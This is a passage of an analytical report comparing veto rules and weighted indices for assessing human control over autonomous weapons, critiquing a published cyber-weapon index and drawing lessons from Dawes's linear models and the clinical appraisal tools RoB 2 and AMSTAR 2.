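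Index makers often get their weights by asking experts to divide 100 points among the items according to importance. Munda and Nardo regard this practice as indefensible for a sum. They recommend asking about the trade directly. A panel would compare two weapons that differ only on two conditions, for example:

- The first scores 0.5 on Override and 0.8 on Predict.
- The second scores 0.8 on Override and some lower value, x, on Predict.

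The panel adjusts x until it has no preference between the weapons. If it settles on 0.44, then a gain of 0.30 on Override is worth a loss of 0.36 on Predict, so the weight on Override must be 1.2 times the weight on Predict, as it is with weights of 0.30 and 0.25. Five conditions need four such comparisons. The method is laborious, and it assumes that the scores are certain, which Munda and Nardo admit is rarely true.

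Asking the panel to name x has a use that Munda and Nardo do not discuss. The panel may refuse, because no amount of foresight would make it accept a weapon that nobody can stop. In that case no weight expresses its view, and Override should have a floor instead. The question is also useful if the panel does name an x. Decancq and Lugo argue in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* that weights reflect value judgements and should be open to public scrutiny. Few people could scrutinise a weight of "0.30", but anyone can have an opinion on whether 0.12 of Predict makes up for 0.10 of Override.

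Weights can measure importance under a different kind of rule, which Munda and Nardo trace to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. The assessor compares two weapons on one condition at a time, and each condition gives its weight as a vote to the better weapon. Economists call this rule non-compensatory, but it does not guard against weapons such as B. B beats A by four votes to one because it is better on four conditions and the size of its shortfall on the fifth does not count. If the fifth condition is Override with a weight of 0.30, B still wins by 0.70 to 0.30. To reverse the result, Override would need more than half the total weight, and the OECD handbook warns against that because a single item would then decide everything. Voting by conditions also only ranks weapons, so it cannot show whether the winner is good enough.

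### The case for a veto

The main argument for the veto is legal. IHL's duties are cumulative, and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes compliance with the laws of armed conflict as the most important element of a weapons review. A reviewer assessing compliance therefore cannot excuse a breach of one duty because the weapon meets another.

This argument covers only conditions that pass the legal version of the necessity test. An assessor who puts ten desirable features on a veto list therefore cannot use the law to justify all ten.

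Another argument against averaging the conditions is that control works like a chain, which fails if any link breaks. To stop a wrong attack, an operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide in time and send a signal that the weapon receives and obeys. If the signal fails, the operator cannot stop the attack, however well they understood the problem, yet the average score across the steps could still be high.

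The comparison with a chain has two weaknesses. Some parts of control, such as a timer and a radio link, work side by side, so one can fail without breaking the chain. And where the steps follow one another, a floor for each step may be too lenient. Suppose a score is the probability that a step works, and five steps each work 90% of the time, independently. The weapon meets a floor of 0.9 on every step, but all five work on the same occasion only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If control does work like a chain, the assessor should multiply the probabilities and set a pass mark for the result.

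The veto is also harder to game. With Nayak and colleagues' weights, a manufacturer who saves money on the abort link and loses 0.10 on Override can restore the total by raising Audit by 0.30. Better logging may well cost less than a reliable link. The OECD handbook similarly notes that countries with some low scores would prefer an additive index to a geometric one. Under a veto, the manufacturer gains nothing from extra logging until the link meets its floor. But manufacturers can game floors too, by doing just enough to reach each one.

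Munda objects to totals on more philosophical grounds, arguing that "good" means nothing without a purpose. Every car is a means of transport, but a good car need not be a good means of transport in a crowded old town. Calories are a sensible unit for comparing diets if the only aim is to eat less, but not if taste and cost matter as well. If human control serves several purposes, such as stopping malfunctions and making someone answerable, then an abort link and a log are good for different things, and it is unclear what a total score of 0.70 measures.

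Defenders of an index can reply that people constantly choose between options that serve several purposes, and that a total is a way of deciding, not a measurement like a temperature. Munda agrees that such options can be compared. But if so, the total is only as well justified as the exchange rates between conditions used to calculate it, and those must also be defended.

### The case for an index

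The veto discards most of what the assessor found. A weapon that scores 0.5 on every condition and one that scores 1 on every condition both pass. If engineers raise the munition's Override score from 0.1 to 0.4, the verdict stays the same, although people may now be able to recall the munition for nearly half its flight. An index reflects the improvement. It can also rank weapons, which helps a commander choose between two that have both passed a review.

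Supporters of the veto can answer that the assessor can keep the findings. A report can list every score next to the verdict, and an assessor can apply floors first and use a total only to rank the weapons that pass. The loss is serious only when readers see just "pass" or "fail", and a total shown alone also hides the individual scores.

An index is also less sensitive to scoring errors than a veto. If five independent, equally weighted scores are each typically off by 0.10 in a random direction, the index is typically off by about 0.045, because some of the errors cancel out. Under a veto, one mistaken score can fail a sound weapon, and each added condition is another chance for such a mistake.

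Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent. If the manufacturer supplied all the test data and the tests were unrealistic, all five scores may be too high. Averaging also makes real defects look smaller. The munition scored 0.1 on Override, 0.6 below its average, and if that score is correct, a rule that treats it as a random error gives a misleading answer.

### Simple sums and expert judgement

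A well-known argument for adding up scores comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, published by Robyn Dawes in 1979, compared expert predictions with simple sums. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit the known outcomes. An "improper" model uses weights that nobody has optimised, and the simplest version puts all items on a common scale and weights them equally.

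One study concerned graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Their teachers later rated how well they had done. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with those later ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, although only 23 of the 111 students could be used for that comparison. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. Dawes reported five such comparisons:

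| What people had to predict | Average judge | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, scored several features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did. The philosophers Bishop and Trout later went further and argued that experts making high-stakes judgements would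 often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula.

Dawes compared sums with unaided judges, so the results are good evidence against the overall judgement that Article 36's 2017 paper comes close to, but not against the veto. A veto is also a fixed rule that gives the same verdict on the same findings every time, so a reviewer who accepts everything Dawes found could use either a sum or a veto.

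Dawes's result is also about prediction. Each correlation in the table compares the sum or the judge with a known outcome, such as a grade or a diagnosis. Human control has no comparable outcome data. Field trials could supply some, such as how often operators stopped a simulated wrong attack in time, but they would not show whether investigators could trace a real strike to someone's decision. So nobody can show that an equally weighted sum measures control better than an experienced reviewer does.

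Dawes anticipated this objection. Universities want to admit students who will flourish throughout their careers, which nobody can measure at admission. He argued that adding up the relevant qualities was still better than intuition, provided people knew which qualities made success more likely. His main example was a dispute over ammunition for the Denver police. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

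The Denver case resembles a weapons review, since there was no known outcome to predict. But it was an easy case for a sum, because the chosen bullet was better than the old one on both counts, and any rule that rewards improvement would have ranked it higher. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than one of these eight on at least one count and no better on the other. Any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. The case does support the division of labour, in which policymakers decided what mattered, experts scored it, and a fixed rule combined the scores. Assessors of human control can copy that with a veto as easily as with an index.

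Dawes also limited his claim that sums work well to cases where a higher score on each item predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Time and Override fit that condition poorly. The ellipse experiment suggests that this may not matter much on average. The experimenters calculated each value by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, so each feature's effect depended on the others. The equally weighted sum still reached 0.97.

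However, a high correlation can hide errors in the cases that matter here. If features are scored from 0 to 1, an ellipse with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 is worth 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.08 under the experimenters' formula, while one with scores of 1, 1 and 0 is worth only 1. The plain sums are 1.8 and 2, so adding ranks the two in the wrong order, as it may do with weapons A and B. Adding ranks most pairs correctly, but its errors involve lopsided items, such as a munition with no recall signal.

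Dawes defended correlation as a measure, arguing that most social decisions are comparisons. A university with a fixed number of places needs to know which applicants are best. A researcher comparing twenty weapons, or a commander choosing between two approved ones, faces a similar choice, so a simple sum is reasonable. But a weapons reviewer usually has one weapon to consider and may have to reject it even if it is better than every other weapon on the market.

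## A published weighted index of human control, worked through

A reviewer who has only one weapon to judge needs a pass mark, and the index that Nayak and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2026 has one. They built it for autonomous cyber weapons, which are state-authorised software that selects its own targets and actions without a person approving each attack. Nothing in the formulas is specific to software. Nayak and colleagues suggest that auditors could also apply them to the recommendation systems of large online platforms.

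### The scores and weights

The assessor scores each condition against fixed descriptions, called anchors, and interpolates between them.

| Condition | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | no documented study of the system's behaviour before deployment | capabilities specified, but no analysis of behaviour that emerges in use | behaviour documented for the whole range of intended use |
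| Predict | 0.25 | the state cannot see how the system selects targets | (none) | the state can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | no way to abort | abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable | a designated operator can abort at any moment |
| Time | 0.10 | an action is irreversible as soon as anyone can observe it | (none) | hours or more pass between the two |
| Audit | 0.10 | no log of individual actions survives | (none) | a body outside the unit can review the logs |

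Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30 on the five conditions, in the table's order. Its total is

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.44.

To support their choice of conditions, Nayak and colleagues cite a study by Verdiesen and Dignum in which panels from the military, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry most consistently chose human control, predictability and accountability as the values that matter for autonomous weapons. They admit that the study shows what people care about, not how much each condition should weigh, and that they found no published survey of weights for these five conditions. They call the weights, the case scores and the numbers behind the pass mark illustrative, and no dataset exists for fitting them.

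### The pass mark

The pass mark is the total of an imagined borderline weapon, one that only just satisfies two rules of IHL. Proportionality sets its Override score at 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Distinction sets its other four scores at π, the probability that the most civilian-like of its possible targets is in fact civilian. Since Override has a weight of 0.30 and the others share 0.70, the pass mark is

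0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R).

Nayak and colleagues choose R = 15. The borderline weapon's Override is then about 0.93, which adds 0.28 to the pass mark. If π is 0.85, the other conditions add 0.595 and the pass mark is 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, the pass mark is 0.98.

A weapon that does at least as well as the borderline weapon on every condition must reach the pass mark, so a weapon below the pass mark is worse than the borderline weapon on at least one condition. But a weapon above the pass mark may also be worse on at least one condition.

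### Eleven incidents and one invented system

Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or major security companies had publicly attributed to states. The totals range from 0.19 to 0.66, well below 0.875.

| Case | Understand | Predict | Override | Time | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon (Chinese access to US infrastructure) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
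| Stuxnet | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| NotPetya (self-spreading program that wiped data) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| WannaCry (self-spreading ransomware) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Industroyer2 (attack thwarted in 2022) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Invented defensive system | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The other six incidents score between 0.21 and 0.28. The invented system defends networks and has passed a public legal review. It may not disrupt or destroy anything outside its own state's networks, legislators review its logs, and an operator can shut it down in real time. Nayak and colleagues invented it because every real defensive tool they found leaves each action to a human analyst.

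The failing verdicts do not depend on the weights. With π at 0.85, each of the eleven incidents scores below the borderline weapon on all five conditions, so its total would be lower than that weapon's under any set of weights. Even Volt Typhoon would need an extra 0.215 on every condition to pass. The invented system passes by a much smaller margin, and lowering its score by 0.035 on every condition would bring it down to the pass mark. Nayak and colleagues call this pass the weakest claim in their paper. They also gave the anchors to three language-model raters, which put the system below the pass mark.

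The case scores also raise some doubts. NotPetya receives 0.29 for Override, although Nayak and colleagues note that it had no built-in abort, which by their anchors suggests a score at or near 0. Their rule is to use the lower anchor when public reports don't cover a condition. Yet none of the 55 scores for real incidents is exactly 0 or 0.5, the only possible lower anchors. Either public reports covered every condition in every incident, including Russian military intelligence's logging practices, or the scorers did not follow the rule strictly.

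Nayak and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that the rule biases scores against their own negative finding. It favors that finding, because lower scores make it easier to conclude that a weapon fails. Given the margin of 0.215, this bias probably changes no verdict.

Another claim is that Override is the "binding constraint" in every incident, even without weighting. But NotPetya and WannaCry fall further short of the borderline weapon on Predict than on Override. Override accounts for the largest part of their shortfall only after the Override gap is multiplied by its weight of 0.30.

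The results also provide little evidence of whether the index can separate good control from bad in real systems, because no real system passed. Nayak and colleagues count three excluded cases as evidence that it can: the SolarWinds intrusion, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack. They excluded the first two because people directed the actions and the third because they could not attribute it to a state. Those are good reasons, but they come from the definition of an autonomous cyber weapon and the rules on attribution, and nobody scored the three cases on the index.

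### Failures that the total hides

A footnote to the derivation acknowledges that the total can hide a failure. A weapon that scores 0.60 on Override and perfectly on everything else totals 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, which is above the pass mark of 0.875. But its Override score is far below 0.93, which the derivation treats as the minimum that proportionality allows. By the anchors, a score of 0.60 is only slightly better than that of an abort signal that may not get through.

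The weights permit worse cases, which Nayak and colleagues do not discuss. If Time is 0 and everything else is perfect, the total is 0.90 and the weapon passes. An operator could then abort at any moment, but each action would already be irreversible by the time anyone could observe it. A weapon that keeps no log can also reach 0.90.

The same arithmetic gives the lowest score on each condition that can still pass when the other four are perfect and π is 0.85:

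| Condition | Borderline weapon's score | Lowest score that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Predict | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Override | 0.93 | 0.583 |
| Time | 0.85 | 0 |
| Audit | 0.85 | 0 |

A manufacturer can raise the total while making one condition worse, by improving the others enough. Starting from the borderline weapon, cutting Override from 0.93 to 0.60 and raising the other four scores from 0.85 to 1 moves the total from 0.875 to 0.88. Nayak and colleagues nevertheless claim that no condition "can be traded away for a higher total". They infer this from the facts that a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores and never falls when a score rises. Both facts are true, but they show only that lowering one score cannot by itself raise the total.

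Even the invented system shows the difference between the two tests. Its total of 0.91 passes until π exceeds 0.90. Its lowest score, 0.85 for Predict, falls below the borderline weapon's once π exceeds 0.85, so the system then fails the condition-by-condition test. If π is 0.88, for instance, the system's total clears the pass mark of 0.896, but its Predict score is 0.03 too low.

The gap widens when the possible targets are mostly military, because the pass mark drops with π while the borderline weapon's Override stays at 0.93. With these weights, the loitering munition from earlier totals 0.625 despite scoring 0.1 for Override, so it passes whenever π is below about 0.49. Over an empty desert, with π at 0.10, the pass mark is only 0.35. Volt Typhoon would pass with π at 0.50, although its Override score is 0.61. Nayak and colleagues consider values of π below 0.54 implausible for the operations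 they studied. They are probably right about intrusions into power and water systems, but lower values may be plausible for an anti-radar weapon.

They respond to the masked failure by saying that the total alone does not certify a weapon. They also require componentwise verification, in which assessors compare each score with the borderline weapon's. This answer is sound, but it means the total no longer affects the verdict. Any weapon that passes every condition also reaches the borderline weapon's total, so the two tests together approve exactly the weapons that the veto rule approves alone. The total can still save an assessor some work, since a weapon below it must have failed at least one condition.

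The treaty language in the same paper leaves out the second test. Under the proposed article, a state answers for harm that its autonomous cyber weapon causes unless it can show that the weapon's total exceeded the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A state whose weapon scored 0.60 on Override could meet the first requirement. The second requirement limits the exemption to weapons that have acted outside their programming, which are the ones people most need to be able to stop. Replacing "total" with "score on every condition" would fix the article.

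Defensive systems pose the opposite problem. They often have no real-time override by design, because they have to react faster than people can. Such a system totals 0.70 if it scores 0 for Override and perfectly on everything else, and it fails whenever π is above 0.60. Nayak and colleagues leave open whether it should fail, since nobody could stop a misfire, or whether defensive systems need a separate pass mark with less weight on Override and more on Audit and Predict. The second option would be deliberate compensation, and an assessor who takes it should say why a good log makes up for a missing stop control. The necessity test offers a better argument, because people may be able to limit a defensive program's effects without an override if it can act only on its own state's networks, and only for moments.

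### Can a harm ratio set the Override score?

The derivation needs a number for acceptable civilian harm, and the law does not set one. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the UN war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found extreme cases easy to judge. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In less extreme cases, the committee wrote, the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values", and a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently.

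An ICRC report on an expert meeting about proportionality likewise finds no set formula in the law, and it cites the view of the tribunal's prosecutors in one case that excessiveness is "not amenable to a precise or mathematical tabulation". It adds that armed forces still make these judgements every day and cancel attacks because of them. Commanders can estimate expected civilian harm with fairly elaborate models, but they have no common unit for comparing it with military advantage, and R is meaningless without one.

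Nayak and colleagues accept part of this. They call the pass mark a normative design choice and note that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. They also show that the exact ratio hardly affects the total, since varying R from 5 to 50 moves the pass mark only from 0.835 to 0.889. The ratio matters more for the Override score itself, which has a weight of only 0.30 in the total. Over the same range, the borderline weapon's Override score rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and the invented system, which scores 0.95 on Override, fails that condition once R exceeds 20.

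Even an agreed ratio would not determine a score for Override without further assumptions. The formula works if an uninterrupted attack would do civilian harm equal in value to its military advantage, and if the Override score is the share of that harm an operator can prevent. The paper does not spell out these assumptions. Under them, a score of 0.93 leaves about a fifteenth of the harm, so the advantage is about 15 times the remaining harm. But the anchors describe whether an abort channel exists and how dependable it is, and a dependable channel may prevent very little harm if the operator notices the problem late. The required score also depends on the assumed harm, and drops from 0.93 to 0.33 if the uninterrupted attack would do only a tenth as much harm as its advantage is worth.

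### Can the chance of hitting a civilian target set the other scores?

π rests on the sensible idea that people need tighter control over a weapon where civilians are likely. That is why the munition's Predict score had to fall when it moved from desert to town. Nayak and colleagues set the required score equal to the probability, and they describe the result as a quantitative statement of the distinction principle.

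Distinction, however, does not depend on the degree of control. According to the ICRC's online casebook on IHL, an attacker may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objectives, and the question of excessive incidental harm arises only for an attack on a lawful target. The ICTY committee also said that a target which does not meet the criteria for a military objective is unlawful. If π is 1, an attack on that target is unlawful however well people control the weapon. Yet a perfectly supervised attack on a hospital would pass both tests of human control, because five perfect scores total 1.00, above the pass mark of 0.98, and each condition is also met separately.

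Nayak and colleagues could answer that the index measures control and leaves the choice of target to other rules. That position is coherent, since a commander who deliberately attacks a hospital with a well-controlled weapon has not lost control of it. But then the required scores cannot come from the principle of distinction. They also write that the framework identifies the point at which autonomous operations against civilian infrastructure cannot comply with the law, and a score that measured only control could not do that. The pass mark of 0.875 is odd for the same reason. It applies when one possible target is 85% likely to be civilian, and an attacker with that much doubt should not attack that target at all. Under Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a house or a school is in military use must presume that it is not.

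The low end has the opposite problem. Against a set of targets with π at 0.05, such as warships far from any shipping lane, the borderline weapon needs only 0.05 for Predict, which by the anchors means that the state can hardly tell how the weapon selects its targets. The state then could not know that π was 0.05, because working out π requires listing the possible targets and judging each one, and Predict measures the ability to list them. The pass mark therefore assumes a good score on Predict, one of the conditions it is supposed to test. It would be safer to set a minimum for Predict that does not depend on π, then raise it for uses near civilians.

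Another problem is that the pass mark adds a requirement derived from distinction to one derived from proportionality, so a surplus on one can cover a deficit on the other. The weapon with 0.60 for Override passes this way. IHL does not allow this because each of its duties must be met separately.

### An older scale for unmanned systems

Engineers scored unmanned systems numerically long before 2026, but they measured the machine's abilities rather than people's control over it. A working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the best documented of these scales, which Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. It has three axes: how complex a mission the system can carry out, how difficult an environment it can cope with, and how little human involvement it needs. A high score on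 the last axis means that people do less, so a high ALFUS score is not evidence of human control.

In one illustration from its software tool, a subtask scores 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2, and the composite is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Dividing by the number of scores instead of the sum of the weights, 2.2, inflates the result. With these weights, two scores of 10 would give 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Huang and colleagues list whether weights should add up to a fixed number among the questions needing more study. Until there were guidelines for weighting the metrics, they allowed only weights of 1 and, for irrelevant metrics, 0.

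By general consensus, the group considered one index for all three axes "over simplified" and greyed it out in its diagram. Huang and colleagues asked whether systems scoring 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; or 7, 2 and 6 on the three axes are comparable just because each set adds up to 15, and left the answer to further research. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) later did combine the scores for drones. It compared several methods, found that some ranked the same data differently, and adopted a weighted product to resolve the problem.

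## What other fields found when they added up scores

Medical researchers have faced the same problem with clinical trials. A trial can go wrong in several ways, and researchers who pool the results of many trials in a meta-analysis have to decide which ones to trust. One method is a quality scale, which adds up points for good design and conduct.

In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues tested how much the choice of scale mattered. They used 25 scales to rate the quality of 17 trials comparing two blood thinners, low-molecular-weight heparin and the older standard heparin, for preventing clots after surgery. For each scale, they pooled the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

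| Number of scales | Result in high-quality trials | Result in low-quality trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | no significant advantage for the newer drug | newer drug better |
| 7 | newer drug better | no significant advantage |
| 12 | similar to the low-quality trials | similar to the high-quality trials |

The estimated reduction in risk from the newer drug in high-quality trials ranged from 37% to 10%, depending on the scale used to rate quality, and the 10% could have been due to chance. The choice of scale could therefore have determined whether a hospital that trusted only high-quality trials switched drugs or kept the old one. The total scores had no significant association with the size of the drug's effect.

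Jüni and colleagues also looked at three features of the trials one at a time. Only one made a significant difference. When the people judging the outcomes knew which drug a patient had received, the trial exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. They concluded that researchers should assess the relevant features individually.

The evidence for that advice is weaker than the evidence against the totals. The 35% could have been anything from 1% to 57%, and testing three irrelevant features gives about a one in seven chance that at least one will look significant. A larger test, *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect* (2002), did not support two of the features usually favoured. According to *Quality of studies included*, neither double blinding nor concealing the next patient's allocation was associated with the treatment effect across 276 trials.

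Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, whose scale was in the comparison, also objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) that Jüni's team had used their 1991 list, which they had since changed. Newer scales might have agreed better.

The study shows that several reasonable-looking total scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same objects, and nothing about weapons makes that less likely. An assessor who approves a weapon on one index should try at least one other before relying on the result. The study does not show that a veto would have done better, because it did not test one and the 25 scales differed in their questions as well as their weights.

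Jüni's team could check the total scores against the drug's measured effect, which a bad trial should distort. This check was indirect, because nobody knew the drug's true effect. Assessments of human control lack even an indirect check, so a misleading index could stay in use for a long time.

### Letting the worst part decide

Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews (studies that collect and appraise all the research on a question), stopped assessing the "quality" of trials. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) explain in *RoB 2* that quality is not well defined and can include things, such as a sample-size calculation, that do not in themselves bias a trial's result. Reviewers instead use Cochrane's tool to judge how far the result might systematically differ from that of a large trial without flaws.

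RoB 2 is the revised version of that tool. It covers five domains:

- how the trial randomised its patients
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- how the trial measured the outcome
- whether the researchers picked which result to report

Assessors answer factual questions about each domain, and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating generally matches the worst domain's rating, so four low-risk domains do not offset a fifth at high risk.

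Like any rule based on the lowest score, this one needs comparable scales, and Cochrane's handbook explains how to keep them comparable. According to Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, an assessor who thinks a problem is not bad enough to condemn the whole result should override the proposed "high" rating for that domain and explain why, rather than keep the rating and soften the overall verdict. A weapon reviewer can do the same. If the reviewer wants to pass a weapon that has fallen below a floor, either the score or the floor is wrong for that use, and the reviewer should correct it in writing.

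RoB 2 also differs from a plain veto because "some concerns" in several domains can add up to an overall "high risk", and strengths in other domains never offset them. An assessor applying the same rule could fail the gun turret, which only just passed the veto, because so many of its conditions are weak at once. The handbook doesn't set how many concerns are too many, so two assessors could differ on the turret.

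The tool also rates individual results rather than whole trials, because a trial may measure deaths reliably but pain poorly. Similarly, people may control a weapon well at sea but poorly in a town.

Strict combination has a drawback, though. Sterne and colleagues report that assessors rated few trials as low risk under the original 2008 tool. A reader who responded to *RoB 2* on the journal's website thought the new version made it easier to get a low-risk rating in a single domain, while the worst domain still set the overall rating. If the reader is right, the revision relaxed the standards for individual domains but kept the strict rule for combining them. Weapon reviewers could come under similar pressure to lower the minimum for a single condition, because that attracts less attention than dropping the veto.

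The comparison with weapons fails in two ways. First, all five domains of RoB 2 concern distortions of one number, the estimated effect of a treatment, so assessors have some basis for comparing a "high" in one with a "high" in another. Override and Audit have no such common effect, since a missing log does not cause a wrong strike. Second, Sterne and colleagues encourage reviewers to group trials by overall risk, so a high-risk trial can stay in the review with a label on it, whereas a weapon that fails its review should not enter service for that use.

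### When almost everything fails

AMSTAR 2 is a tool for appraising systematic reviews themselves. Its 16 items include seven that its designers, Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, treat as critical. A sound review should register its plan in advance, search the literature adequately, justify each study it excludes, assess the bias in the studies it includes, pool them by appropriate methods, take bias into account when interpreting the results, and check whether unpublished studies might have changed them. The rating depends on how many of the seven a review fails:

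- High: no critical flaw and at most one other weakness.
- Moderate: no critical flaw but more than one other weakness.
- Low: one critical flaw.
- Critically low: more than one critical flaw.

Shea and colleagues strongly recommend against adding up the items in AMSTAR 2. Users of the original AMSTAR had often done so, and the tool's website helped them. The designers accepted that a total "may disguise critical weaknesses", as the munition's total did. Some users still average the answers. *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews*, an appraisal of reviews cited in guidelines on low back pain, gives a mean AMSTAR 2 adherence of 79.3% alongside the official ratings.

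The official ratings, however, tend to cluster at the low end of the scale. The largest sample in the table below comes from *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies*. The others are from *Quality assessment and umbrella review of systematic reviews about dance*, *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* and *Outcomes of total hip and knee arthroplasty in special populations*.

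| Subject of the reviews | Reviews | High | Moderate | Low | Critically low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma treatments | 200 | 17 | 47 | 19 | 117 (59%) |
| Dance for Parkinson's disease | 55 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 38 (69%) |
| Probiotics for irritable bowel syndrome | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 (67%) |
| Exercise and markers of ageing in the blood | 21 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 (52%) |
| Hip and knee replacement | 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 (94%) |

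In total, 200 of the 320 reviews are in the lowest category and 24 in the highest. These ratings barely help a doctor find the best review of probiotics, since all 27 are rated "low" or "critically low".

Most of these reviews may really be bad, but part of the crowding comes from a single item, which requires a review to list the studies it excluded and justify leaving them out. All 27 probiotics reviews failed it, as did all 14 reviews in *An overview of systematic reviews of economic evaluations*, although all 14 had searched the literature comprehensively. If every review fails a critical item, none can score above "low", which leaves only two of the four categories available.

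Shea and colleagues argue that without a list of excluded studies, nobody can tell what effect the exclusions had. But a team could exclude studies for excellent reasons and not print the list. The list is evidence that the team met the condition, so in this report's terms it is closer to a measure than to a necessary condition. AMSTAR 2 also allows no benefit of the doubt, because an assessor who finds no information must answer "no". Outside assessors of weapons would constantly face this problem, since a ministry may have tested a weapon thoroughly and kept the results secret. A veto on weapons without published test results would then fail nearly all of them, good or bad, and would mostly measure secrecy.

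The threshold for failing an item also has a large effect. Assessors can answer "partial yes" to some items, and the raters of the exercise reviews counted a critical flaw only where the answer was "no". Of the 200 melanoma reviews, 15 fully met the item on exclusions, 120 partly met it and 65 failed it. If a "partial yes" had counted as a failure, at least 185 reviews would have been "low" or "critically low" instead of 136.

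Raters do not always apply the rule consistently either. In the probiotics sample, 21 reviews lacked both a prior protocol and a list of exclusions. Those are two critical flaws, so at least 21 reviews should have been rated "critically low", but only 18 were. One of the hip and knee reviews met all seven critical items but was still rated "low". Under Shea and colleagues' scheme it would normally be "moderate", though raters can go lower when a review has many lesser weaknesses.

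There is also little evidence that the ratings track other faults. The melanoma study looked for spin, meaning abstracts that present findings more favourably than the results justify, and found no significant association between spin and the AMSTAR 2 rating. Spin is only one outcome, and a carefully conducted review can still have an abstract that overstates its findings. But the designers admit that they did not validate the revised tool extensively, so there is not much more reason here to trust a strict rule for critical items than to trust the totals that Jüni tested.

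Reviews do not always crowd into the lowest ratings. Of the 90 reviews cited in the back-pain guidelines, 24% were rated "high" and only 14% "low" or "critically low". Guideline panels presumably choose better reviews than a database search turns up, so the rule had more good reviews to separate from bad ones. The raters may also have been lenient, since missing protocols and unexplained exclusions were common in these reviews too.

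Shea and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They call their list of critical items a suggestion and ask appraisers to settle their own before they start, since someone who picks the critical items after seeing the answers can produce any rating they like. If a review only pools an established group of trials, for instance, an incomplete literature search may not matter. A list also works less well for reviews of a different kind, as Puljak, Bala and colleagues (2023) found in *AMSTAR 2 is only partially applicable to systematic reviews of non-intervention studies*. Two of the seven critical items also lack explicit instructions, according to Spineli (2025) in *The AMSTAR 2 publication lacks explicit instructions*. Assessors should be able to say what failing a condition looks like before they use it to veto a weapon.

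Crowding at the bottom is less damaging for a weapons reviewer than for a doctor, because the doctor has to treat the patient on the best evidence available, however poor, while the reviewer can refuse every weapon. If no weapon leaves people in control, refusing them all is correct. But if a veto fails nearly everything, the reviewer should find out which condition is responsible and run the necessity test on it again. The failures stand if the condition passes, but if it turns out to be a measure, such as a particular kind of document, it should come off the list.

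### An index that met its test

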